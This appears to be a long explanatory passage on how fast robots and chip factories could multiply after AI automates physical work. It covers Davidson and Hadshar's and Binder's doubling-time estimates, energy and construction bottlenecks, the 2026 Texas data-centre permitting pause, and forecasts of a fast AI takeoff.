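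If an artificial skin has to survive a month of hard use, for example, the test takes a month, and engineers who need the result before making the next version can't complete more than 12 versions a year. They could test many designs side by side, or use more pressure and heat to wear the skin out sooner. But a harsher test may cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use, so engineers still have to check its results against the slow test.

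## How fast could robots build more robots?

A company can copy a better control program to all its robots in minutes, but each additional robot takes metal, motors, electricity and factory time. If robots could do all the physical work of industry, they could build and run the factories that make robots, and each generation would help to produce the next. Rapidly accelerating growth might follow, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an "industrial explosion" in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Their paper, which they describe as a rough research note, assumes that robots become capable enough and examines how fast growth would then be.

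### Three stages

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could follow what they do, advise them and coordinate their work with everyone else's. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three factors:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
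- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** This is roughly the gap between top firms and average ones.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** AI would take over office work, and many people would switch to manual jobs.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to 10. The factor of 3 for firms looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average factory, and that only about a third of the spread between factories comes from things AI could change, such as management. Using 1.5 instead of 3 would cut the product from 12 to 6. The factor for workers, however, may be too low. A comment under *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that this factor assumes a bell curve, whereas the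 best workers may be many times better than the average.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole could reproduce even though no single robot would build a copy of itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because existing equipment fits the human body, but more specialised machines would probably take over later. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology the network could double about once a year at first.

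The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Small things can reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their mass for absorbing materials. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar prefer flies and rats as a guide, because the machines would have to be sophisticated enough to rebuild a whole economy. They originally called doubling in days or weeks an upper bound on speed. A commenter objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a robot can run. One of them agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but replied that the true limit could also be slower, because nobody knows whether anything as simple as a fruit fly could rebuild an economy.

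### Why it would lag behind the software loop

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, there are far more records of how people do it, and it happens entirely on computers.

They also expect it to run more slowly at first, because robot technology improves more slowly than AI. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and chips double in computing power per dollar in about two years. For robots, they estimate a doubling time of one to four years. That range is based on figures from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15% to 20% a year and later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40% a year.

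The loop also has a longer generation time. A company that has just trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it, but a company that had just designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

### Estimating doubling time from payback

The robot doubling time is how long it takes for the stock of robots, and the factories and supplies that support it, to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it from payback times, which are how long machines take to produce as much value as they cost.

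For factories, they divide the value of the physical capital by the value it adds each year. US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, so the payback time is about two years. (The post gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) They argue that AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

Their second estimate starts from a humanoid robot:

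1. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and one that matches a highly productive worker does twice as much again. Its work is worth about $240,000 a year.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.
4. That cost includes only a small share of the factory, which normally has about ten years to pay for itself. If the robots have to double every year, new factories must pay for themselves in one year, so this part of the cost rises tenfold. Building factories in a hurry costs more too. These corrections raise the doubling time to one or two years.
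5. If half the cost of making a robot is human mental work that AI could do almost for free, the time halves, to about a year or less.

The result depends mostly on the second step. If a robot produced only as much as an average worker, it would take two and a half years to pay for itself, even before counting the cost of new factories. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first. They also report its result somewhat inconsistently, giving a doubling time of around a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix.

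### Binder's input-output tables

A factory's payback time leaves out the mines and power stations that supply it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder says Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

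The calculation in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has four steps:

1. For each of 398 industries, the tables show how much it buys from every other industry per dollar of output.
2. Companion tables show how much equipment and building space each industry needs, and how fast these wear out.
3. Binder sets consumption to zero, so everything left after inputs and repairs becomes new productive capacity.
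4. He finds the mix of industries in which all of them grow at the same rate and none runs short of supplies. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest such rate.

Suppose, for example, that an economy has only one industry, with $100 of capital that produces $100 of goods a year. If it uses $40 of those goods as inputs and $10 for repairs, the remaining $50 becomes new capital, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

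The table shows Binder's results for the real US economy, converted into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
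| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of the robots themselves has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour nearly around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time in the second row only from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots make up 1.4% of output, compared with 17% for machinery and nearly 20% for construction. Most of the effort in a self-reproducing robot economy would therefore go into buildings, machines and metals.

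The result also holds outside the United States. Using coarser data, Binder got doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 wealthy countries, after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.

The case for fast growth depends mainly on the assumption that machines can take over every job in these industries. If they can't, factories would run out of workers, and most of the new capacity would stand idle. Binder accepts this, and says that predicting slow growth in effect means predicting that full automation won't happen. He also argues that a few tasks machines can't do would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. The arithmetic seems right, but the freed workers would need to have the right skills and live in the right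 places.

The calculation therefore shows what would follow from full automation, but not how likely full automation is. Somebody who reposted the podcast interview by Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, likewise wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". People can also expect an intelligence explosion without expecting an industrial one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion but forecasts economic growth orders of magnitude below what theorists of explosive growth expect.

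### From today's production to millions of robots

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Humanoids are a very small part of the total. In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar estimated that fewer than 100,000 had ever been produced, and most of those were companion robots such as Pepper, of which SoftBank made about 27,000. There were far fewer humanoids designed for factory work, such as Tesla's. The count will be out of date by now, but any industrial explosion would still start from a low base.

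Robot production is also far from automated. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital in general. Binder describes humanoids as low-volume products that need a lot of custom engineering. Robots load parts and weld in some factories, but people still build and run the factories that make robots.

Going from 100,000 humanoids to 20 million would be a 200-fold increase, which takes 7.6 doublings.

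| Doubling time | Time for a 200-fold increase |
|---|---|
| Six years, like the most recent doubling of all robots | about 46 years |
| Two years, like solar panels, smartphones and electric cars when demand was high | about 15 years |
| One year | 7.6 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | about 4.9 years |

Binder's model of the transition, in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, reaches 20 million robots even sooner, after about four years with factories running day and night. That means the number of robots doubles roughly every six months. Robot production can grow faster than the rest of the economy because it starts from almost nothing and existing industries can supply the metal, motors and electronics. For comparison, Binder cites an estimate by Epoch AI that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.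 Once existing factories had switched over, further growth would depend on building new ones.

### How experience could shorten the doubling time

The last row of the table assumes that robots get cheaper to make as companies make more of them. Engineers have seen this pattern in many industries and call it an experience curve. Workers and engineers find wasteful steps, improve the tools and redesign the product, so each doubling of production tends to cut the cost by a similar percentage. If making a robot takes half as much work and equipment, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves.

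Davidson and Hadshar compare how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs in different sectors. Their ranges are 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. For robots they have only a figure of 1 from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before growth became twice as fast.

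In the 4.9-year case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the rest take three months each. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the 200-fold increase would take about two years. If it halved after every five, the increase would take 6.3 years. In all three cases the doubling times add up to a finite total. Taken literally, this means the number of robots would become infinite within two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, six years if it halved after every three, and ten years if it halved after every five. The growth model for software had the same problem when r was above 1. In practice, the curve would have to flatten at some point.

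Davidson and Hadshar show that extrapolating the experience curve too far gives unrealistic results. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, roughly 30 doublings from the number in 2025. After those doublings, their middle estimate of the curve gives a doubling time of a few hours, and their most aggressive estimate gives less than a second, which no factory could achieve.

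Applying the curve to the early doublings also has problems. Davidson and Hadshar's middle figure of three doublings is the inverse of the r of about 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole US economy. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort rather than the number of goods produced, so using the figure here assumes that research on robots doubles every time the number of robots does.

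A bigger problem is that cheaper robots would barely change Binder's result, because robots are a small part of what the economy would have to build. Construction and machinery would have to get cheaper too, and Davidson and Hadshar admit that any type of equipment with a less favourable curve could hold growth back.

Binder repeated his calculation with US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Manufacturers learned a great deal in those seven decades, but they mostly used what they learned to replace workers with machines. That made goods cheaper but increased the amount of equipment needed to produce them. If labour became nearly free, manufacturers would have a reason to learn to use less equipment instead, but past cost curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

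Robots could start by reviving old methods. A 1947 steel mill that employed 50 people might suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill that employed five but used far more machinery. Binder estimates that older methods, cheaper short-lived equipment and factories without offices or other facilities for people could together cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, without any new technology.

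A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that superhuman AI might also learn more from each robot it made. One author expected this to be a one-off gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach any given cost after making a tenth as many, and costs would then fall along the same curve as before. The commenter replied that good engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt where others would fail about a thousand times first. The author then accepted that AI might follow a steeper curve, or keep improving after people had plateaued.

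### Materials, energy and machine tools

Another commenter objected that robots can't make factories from nothing, and that the prices of land, energy and raw materials would rise sharply. The authors replied that their estimate already includes the normal cost of obtaining materials, and that companies have always found new deposits or substitutes when materials became scarce. A third commenter thought this track record was too short to settle the matter. The economy has grown tenfold four or five times in the past 10,000 years, the commenter argued, so it would not be very surprising if resources ran short during the next three tenfold increases.

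Of the metals Binder examined, copper is the clearest problem. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times the present size, new ore would contain about 0.15%, and mining would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant. Binder finds that poorer ores would slow growth very little for the first several doublings, because mining is only about 1% of output.

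Energy is a tighter limit. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels and batteries at the costs he expects for 2030, the doubling time rises from about 0.9 to 1.5 years. The 1.5-year figure assumes only four hours of storage. A commenter said this was not nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

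A commenter on the original post had similarly argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself in less than one to four years, because a solar panel takes that long to produce the energy needed to make another. Others pointed out that this limit applies only to current panels. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder later designed, on paper, a much lighter solar grid whose parts need to last only a year. The grid could double in roughly ten days to a month, including the factories that make its parts. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so the objection still holds for the first few doublings.

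Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, would be scarce at first but probably not for long. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output would be about 16 times what it is now. But Binder calculates that the machine tool industry, running day and night, could produce enough to replace its own equipment in about a month, including everything it buys from suppliers. He is less sure about advanced computer chips. Commenters on Part 1 suggested that chip production might be the real bottleneck, which he doubted but had not investigated in detail.

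### Construction time and permits

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. A delay doesn't limit growth directly, since companies can start new factories before they finish the last ones, but it ties up capital that could otherwise be producing something. For an economy with a single industry, Binder gives a formula equivalent to this:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

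If the rate without delay is 0.79, the economy doubles in about 0.9 years. If every piece of equipment took three years to enter service, the rate would fall to about 0.31 and the doubling time would rise to 2.2 years.

Delays that long would mostly affect particular industries. According to one commenter, a new mine takes an average of more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. One of the authors replied that robots could still double every year if companies built eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. The arithmetic is correct, but companies would have to commit to those mines three doublings before anyone needed the ore, and they would already need to have found the deposits.

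Permits are harder to model because they depend on political decisions. Davidson and Hadshar assume that people cause no delays, and Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI removes all the time companies spend on regulation. According to the notes to Forethought's podcast with Binder, the economy could still double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible if regulation only slows construction, since a two-year delay for buildings raises the doubling time in Binder's model from 0.9 to about 1.4 years, but not if governments forbid the factories. Binder thinks governments couldn't all keep forbidding them, because any country that allowed them would become vastly richer than the rest.

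### Who would want all this output

*The Industrial Explosion* "implicitly assumes 100% reinvestment", as a co-author conceded in the comments, but people currently consume about four fifths of what the economy produces. If only a fifth of output went into new capacity, the co-author said, doublings would take five times as long. A one-year doubling time would become five years, and the 200-fold increase would take 38 years instead of 7.6.

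Demand seems sufficient for the first few doublings of output, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, the strongest reason to keep building is competition. If two countries start with the same industrial output and one reinvests all of it while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice as much output after two years, and could use it to make weapons. Binder considers it conservative to assume that half of all output goes into new capacity, which gives a doubling time of about 20 months. A world without such rivalry might well choose to consume more and grow more slowly.

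### Growing every part together

Annual doubling also requires every industry in the supply chain to grow in step, because a factory with plenty of robots and steel still can't run without electricity. Today's economy has the wrong proportions for this, with too many shops and offices and too few machine makers. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metal production double within months, while electricity grows the slowest of the essential industries. Power plants need a lot of capital, and the electricity industry is already so large that there is little spare capacity to redirect. Tearing down surplus buildings for their materials would save a few months at most.

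If half of all output goes into new capacity and construction takes half a year, electricity production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again after another 2.3 years. With less investment and longer delays, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. The model starts from a mature automated economy, so these figures exclude the time needed to develop reliable robots and build the first robot factories. If AI had already led companies to build more power plants and automated factories by then, the transition would be shorter.

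## Would robots and chip factories speed AI progress up or hold it back?

AI runs on chips, and chips need factories, buildings and electricity, so growth in physical industry could speed up AI progress. Forethought describes two such feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and machines for making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, along with the power plants and data centres to run them. Both loops are much slower than the software loop. If AI progress comes to depend on new chips, these two loops will probably hold it back for several years before they speed it up.

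*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far each loop could go. The table combines these figures with Forethought's estimates of the delays and of the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself.

| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | About 10 trillion-fold | 50% |
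| Chip technology | Months to adapt a factory, then many months to make the chips | About a million-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 300,000-fold on Earth | 80% |

The percentages are very rough, and they leave out obstacles that people create, such as regulation and conflict.

### Better chips

Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps to design chips, but Forethought expects companies to automate chip research later than software research. Specialists at companies that don't build AI pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, so there is less data to train AI on. The tasks are also more varied, and engineers have to test their ideas on real equipment.

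The delay before an improvement in chipmaking takes effect depends on what AI improves. A factory can often start making a new chip design from a company such as NVIDIA with the equipment it already has. A better lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, takes longer because its maker must first build it and install it in a factory.

Davidson and colleagues calculate the room for improvement from the energy that computing needs:

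1. Landauer's limit, a law of physics, allows ordinary computers to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits of information per joule of energy.
2. A basic arithmetic operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits, or roughly 10 with the intermediate steps.
3. A perfect chip could therefore do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
4. The best chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. They round this down to a million.

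Current methods of making chips can deliver only a small part of that improvement. Epoch AI estimates their limit at about 200-fold, and Ord likewise thinks that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. A 200-fold gain would still be very large, and it would also ease the shortage of electricity, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can do twice as much computing if its chips do twice as much per joule.

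Better chips could also revive a software loop that was fading. The amount of AI research a company can run is its software efficiency multiplied by its computing power. Suppose r for software has fallen to 0.7, so that doubling all past research effort doubles software efficiency only 0.7 times. That is too low to sustain acceleration on its own. If the same research effort also doubles chip performance 0.5 times, the amount of AI research doubles 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times, and progress accelerates because the total is above 1. Davidson and colleagues add up the values of r for all the loops in this way.

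Their own estimate for chip technology is about 4, much higher than 0.5. They start from the historical figure of about 5 and reduce it to 3, because human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research and AI would replace only that part. They then double it to 6, because more computing power also lets developers train more capable models. Finally, they reduce it to about 4 because researchers have used up the easier ideas. They accept that it may be lower still, because experts think the current type of chip is approaching its limits.

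The reduction from 5 to 3 may be too small, because extra thinking may soon achieve very little without more laboratories and test machines.

Adding the values of r also leaves out how long old chips stay in use. If new chips are twice as fast and a company replaces a fifth of its chips each year, its computing power rises by only 20% in the first year.

### More chips

Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Davidson and MacAskill, argues that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also get better as their number grows, output more than doubles. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider this loop the most likely to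 accelerate.

One estimate of how far AI chip production could grow starts from electricity use. In early 2025, data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI chips used roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, or somewhat less now, since it has probably risen since then. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together, these two factors would allow growth of about 300,000-fold, and solar power in space could in principle multiply that by another billion.

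A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18 doublings. If the stock of robots and factories doubled about once a year, as Forethought tentatively estimates for current technology, the increase would take about 18 years. This loop therefore can't produce a fast takeoff by itself unless the doubling time first becomes much shorter.

The loops would run at the same time, and Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. If the strengths of the first two were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration would be 82.5%, even before counting their combined effect. Forethought's 75% is lower partly because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all of them would be weak if extra intelligence did little to help research.

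### From a chip design to a running data centre

If an AI system invented a chip that did twice as much computing per joule, most AI companies would need TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced chips, to manufacture it. TSMC says its customers now start working with it at least two to three years in advance, according to an earnings call published by SemiWiki, a chip industry website. If TSMC's factories are full, somebody has to build another. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on a call quoted by SemiWiki that building a factory takes two to three years, with "no shortcuts", and reaching full output takes another one to two years.

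| Step | Current duration | What AI or robots could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design the chip and prepare it for production | At least two to three years | AI could do much of the design, but not the physical tests |
| Make a stock of chips in an existing factory | Many months | Little, because machines already do most of the handling and each layer of a chip has to wait for the last |
| Build another chip factory, if needed | Two to three years | Robots could speed up construction |
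| Bring the factory to full output | One to two years | AI could find faults sooner, but test batches take time |
| Build the data centre | Perhaps one to two years, like most factories | Robots could speed up construction |
| Get permits and a grid connection | Varies widely | Robots could build power lines, but officials still decide |
| Train a model on the new chips | About three months | Better algorithms could reduce the training needed |

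Some of these steps can overlap. A company can build the data centre while TSMC prepares the chip, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

If TSMC has room in an existing factory, going from chip design to a trained model might take 39 months, with 30 for design and preparation, six for production and three for training. If AI cut the first stage to 10 months, the total would fall to 19 months, making the cycle about twice as fast. Robots would contribute almost nothing, because no factory would need to be built.

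If the chip needs a new factory, getting the factory running becomes the longest chain of steps. A factory that takes 30 months to build and another 18 to reach full output takes four years in total. Designing the chip faster would save no time, because the design would already be ready before the factory. Robots that halved the construction time would cut the total to two years and nine months. So AI alone can speed up the chip-technology loop while factories have spare capacity, but once they are full, the loop speeds up only as fast as construction does.

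### Shortages in late 2026

S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC's factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter, so full use would have increased output by only about 3.5%. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by more than 40% in 2026 and raised its planned investment for the year to $60–64 billion, compared with about $40 billion in 2025. By Wei's figures, a factory begun at the end of 2026 would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

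Earlier investments will increase chip supply sooner. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists three new factories for 3-nanometre chips, which are among the most advanced in production. One in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting equipment from an older process in Taiwan. Even so, TechSoda expected in the spring that supply would stay tight for the next three years.

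Processors also need fast memory, which other companies make, and advanced packaging to join the two. A shortage of either can hold up finished processors. TSMC is spending part of its extra investment on packaging, but its factories can't relieve a memory shortage.

Electricity could be just as hard to get. By August, companies had asked ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, to connect more than 1,800 large projects, about 90% of them data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* puts their combined demand at more than 474 gigawatts, while the state's total demand has never gone much above 90. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. By contrast, Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* cites estimates that data centres in Texas currently use about 3.4 gigawatts, with another 4.7 under construction and nearly 29 planned.

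Most of the projects in the queue will therefore never be built. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects from its first group study and conditionally put 204 in its top tier. Those 204 would still together need 66.4 gigawatts, nearly 20 times what the state's data centres use today. Life:Powered, an advocacy group that favours gas, coal and nuclear power, says the region has added only 4 gigawatts of gas since 2021, along with more than 30 of solar and 20 of storage. If solar panels produce a quarter of their maximum on average, about five years of building has added the equivalent of roughly 12 gigawatts of steady supply, less than a fifth of what the top tier alone would need.

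Robots could build power plants faster, but connecting to the grid would still require permission. A 2025 Texas law also requires users of 75 megawatts or more to make certain disclosures and to cut their use in some circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman. A company can avoid part of the grid-connection queue by generating its own electricity, but it then needs fuel, equipment and usually an environmental permit.

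### Whether AI progress has to wait for construction

If better software is enough for a fast takeoff, the slow construction of robots and chip factories would not protect people from it. In the tenfold calculation, full automation makes AI progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. A chip factory begun at the start of that period would still be under construction at the end. The resulting AI would run on existing chips and would not need robots to improve itself.

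Physical delays would still slow anything the AI had to build, such as new factories or weapons, but not what it could do through computers. The delays might also shrink. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months. The resulting AI finds faster ways to build chip factories, so the hardware loops start before the software loop has noticeably slowed.

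The conclusion reverses if AI researchers achieve little without more chips for experiments. The evidence on this is mixed. Suppose research effort can grow only as fast as the supply of those chips, which doubles once a year. With r at 1.39, software would then double 1.39 times a year, improving about 2.6-fold. That is slightly slower than the threefold yearly improvement of recent years, so AI would keep advancing quickly but wouldn't explode. If robots later cut the doubling time for chips to six months, software would improve about sevenfold a year. In this case, robots would set off the acceleration, unless only full-sized experiments were informative and companies' largest models grew as fast as their supply of chips.

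Forethought describes two scenarios in which hardware determines the pace of AI progress. In the "gradual" scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to sustain acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, speeds up as robots expand chip production, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows, and hardware feedback loops become the main driver some time later.

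The bumpy scenario fits the evidence on software fairly well, since r for software seems to be close to 1 and should fall as the easier ideas run out. METR's finding that chips were unlikely to stop progress at Anthropic within a year doesn't count against this scenario, because Anthropic was still adding chips. If the scenario is right, people might mistake the slowdown after the burst for the end of the intelligence explosion while factories for the next stage were already being built.

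### Counting factories and megawatts

Physical growth is much easier to see than software research. A chip factory takes years to build on a large site, and a big data centre needs land, permits and a power supply. If AI progress depended on building these, governments could see an acceleration coming years ahead and would have several chances to stop it.

Texas showed in 2026 how quickly that can happen. On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. In response, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, paused approvals the same day for switching on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. The regulator resumed in November and soon afterwards reportedly approved an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's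 *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But as of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had ended its pause.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the audit's survey had more than 250 questions and that 95% of the projects had answered by 3 December. A proposed standard contract would make some of this reporting routine by requiring large users to report their energy and water use and allowing ERCOT to check the figures.

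The public will see much less of it. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six had indicated they were open to it. ERCOT then offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact location, and it will not name the projects that refuse.

Texas did not set out to track AI either. Argus Media's *Texas halts data center approvals* (2026) lists power, water, on-site generation, tax incentives, ownership and effects on local communities among the subjects of the audit. These figures can show how much electricity a data centre uses, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI model. The queue was also a poor guide to future growth. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

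Software progress can increase AI capability without increasing electricity use. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a 100-megawatt data centre can do work after one year that would previously have taken 300 megawatts, and after three years work that would have taken 2,700, while still drawing 100. Governments that track megawatts can therefore detect a takeoff that depends on construction, but they would miss one driven by software.

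Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular research workloads without shutting down the whole site. This oversight would also cover software progress, because even the best algorithm needs chips to run on. However, officials would depend on AI companies and data-centre operators to identify which workloads were automated AI research. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

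Governments may not want to slow data centre construction. Alabama's main electricity company plans to cut customers' rates by $160 million in 2027, mostly because it expects more income from data centres. A state that turns them away could lose money to its neighbours. But Texas voters replaced Governor Abbott, who had welcomed the industry, with Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January 2027. Companies could respond by building elsewhere.

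The stakes between countries would be military as well as commercial. Forethought's podcast discusses how a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. It also considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race because they could build faster.

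The effect of any restriction would depend on which loop mattered most. Improving chip technology would involve the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, each of which controls companies that the others need. Expanding chip production with robots would favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, and Forethought names China and Saudi Arabia as examples. A limit on factory construction that those countries didn't join would mostly change where the factories were built.

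## How likely do researchers and forecasters think a fast takeoff is?

A forecast of a fast takeoff depends on both when AI will be able to do AI research by itself and how fast progress will be after that. Somebody who doesn't expect full automation until 2045 can still expect a fast takeoff once it happens. When a forecast was made also matters. METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on 5 November 2026, and several prominent forecasters changed their dates within days.

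### Speed after full automation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress would happen in one year once AI could do all AI research. They gave a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress at the current pace, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Both figures assume full automation, so someone who accepts them and thinks full automation in 2027 is 50% likely should give about a 30% chance to full automation in 2027 followed by more than three years' worth of progress in one year.

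Their model has three main inputs: how much automation speeds up research at the start, the returns to research effort (r) afterwards, and how far software is from its limits. The growth model can show roughly how the first two interact. The table shows how many years of software progress, at the old pace, would happen in the first year after automation, assuming that a = 1 and that software doubled every six months before automation.

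| Initial speed-up | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 4 times | 2.2 | 4 | Software hits its limits within about 7 months |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 10 | Software hits its limits within about 3 months |

A large enough initial jump exceeds three years' worth of progress even if improvement then slows. The limits of software matter more for ten years' worth. At a doubling every six months, three years is six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, while ten years is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold. Recent AI progress has also come from larger training runs, so software alone would have to improve even more to match it.

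Davidson and Houlden's results also depend on how well many AI researchers can work in parallel, which the growth model represents with the parameter a. If research effort rose 1,000-fold, progress in the model would be eight times as fast with a at 0.3, but only twice as fast with a at 0.1.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes Davidson's earlier estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. That last step would be a fast takeoff as defined here, though people often called the forecast a slow takeoff because it had no sudden jump.

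METR has run a pilot study on how such an acceleration would affect society. Its paper, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on difficult months-long projects in under a decade. In some economic models, automating AI research would then compress many years of progress into months.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra extrapolates from a speed-up she thinks has already happened. If Anthropic's researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year, better models should arrive sooner and speed them up further. She says that extending this "naively" leads to superintelligence within a year of November 2026.

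She says the conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and that her estimate of the current uplift is very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

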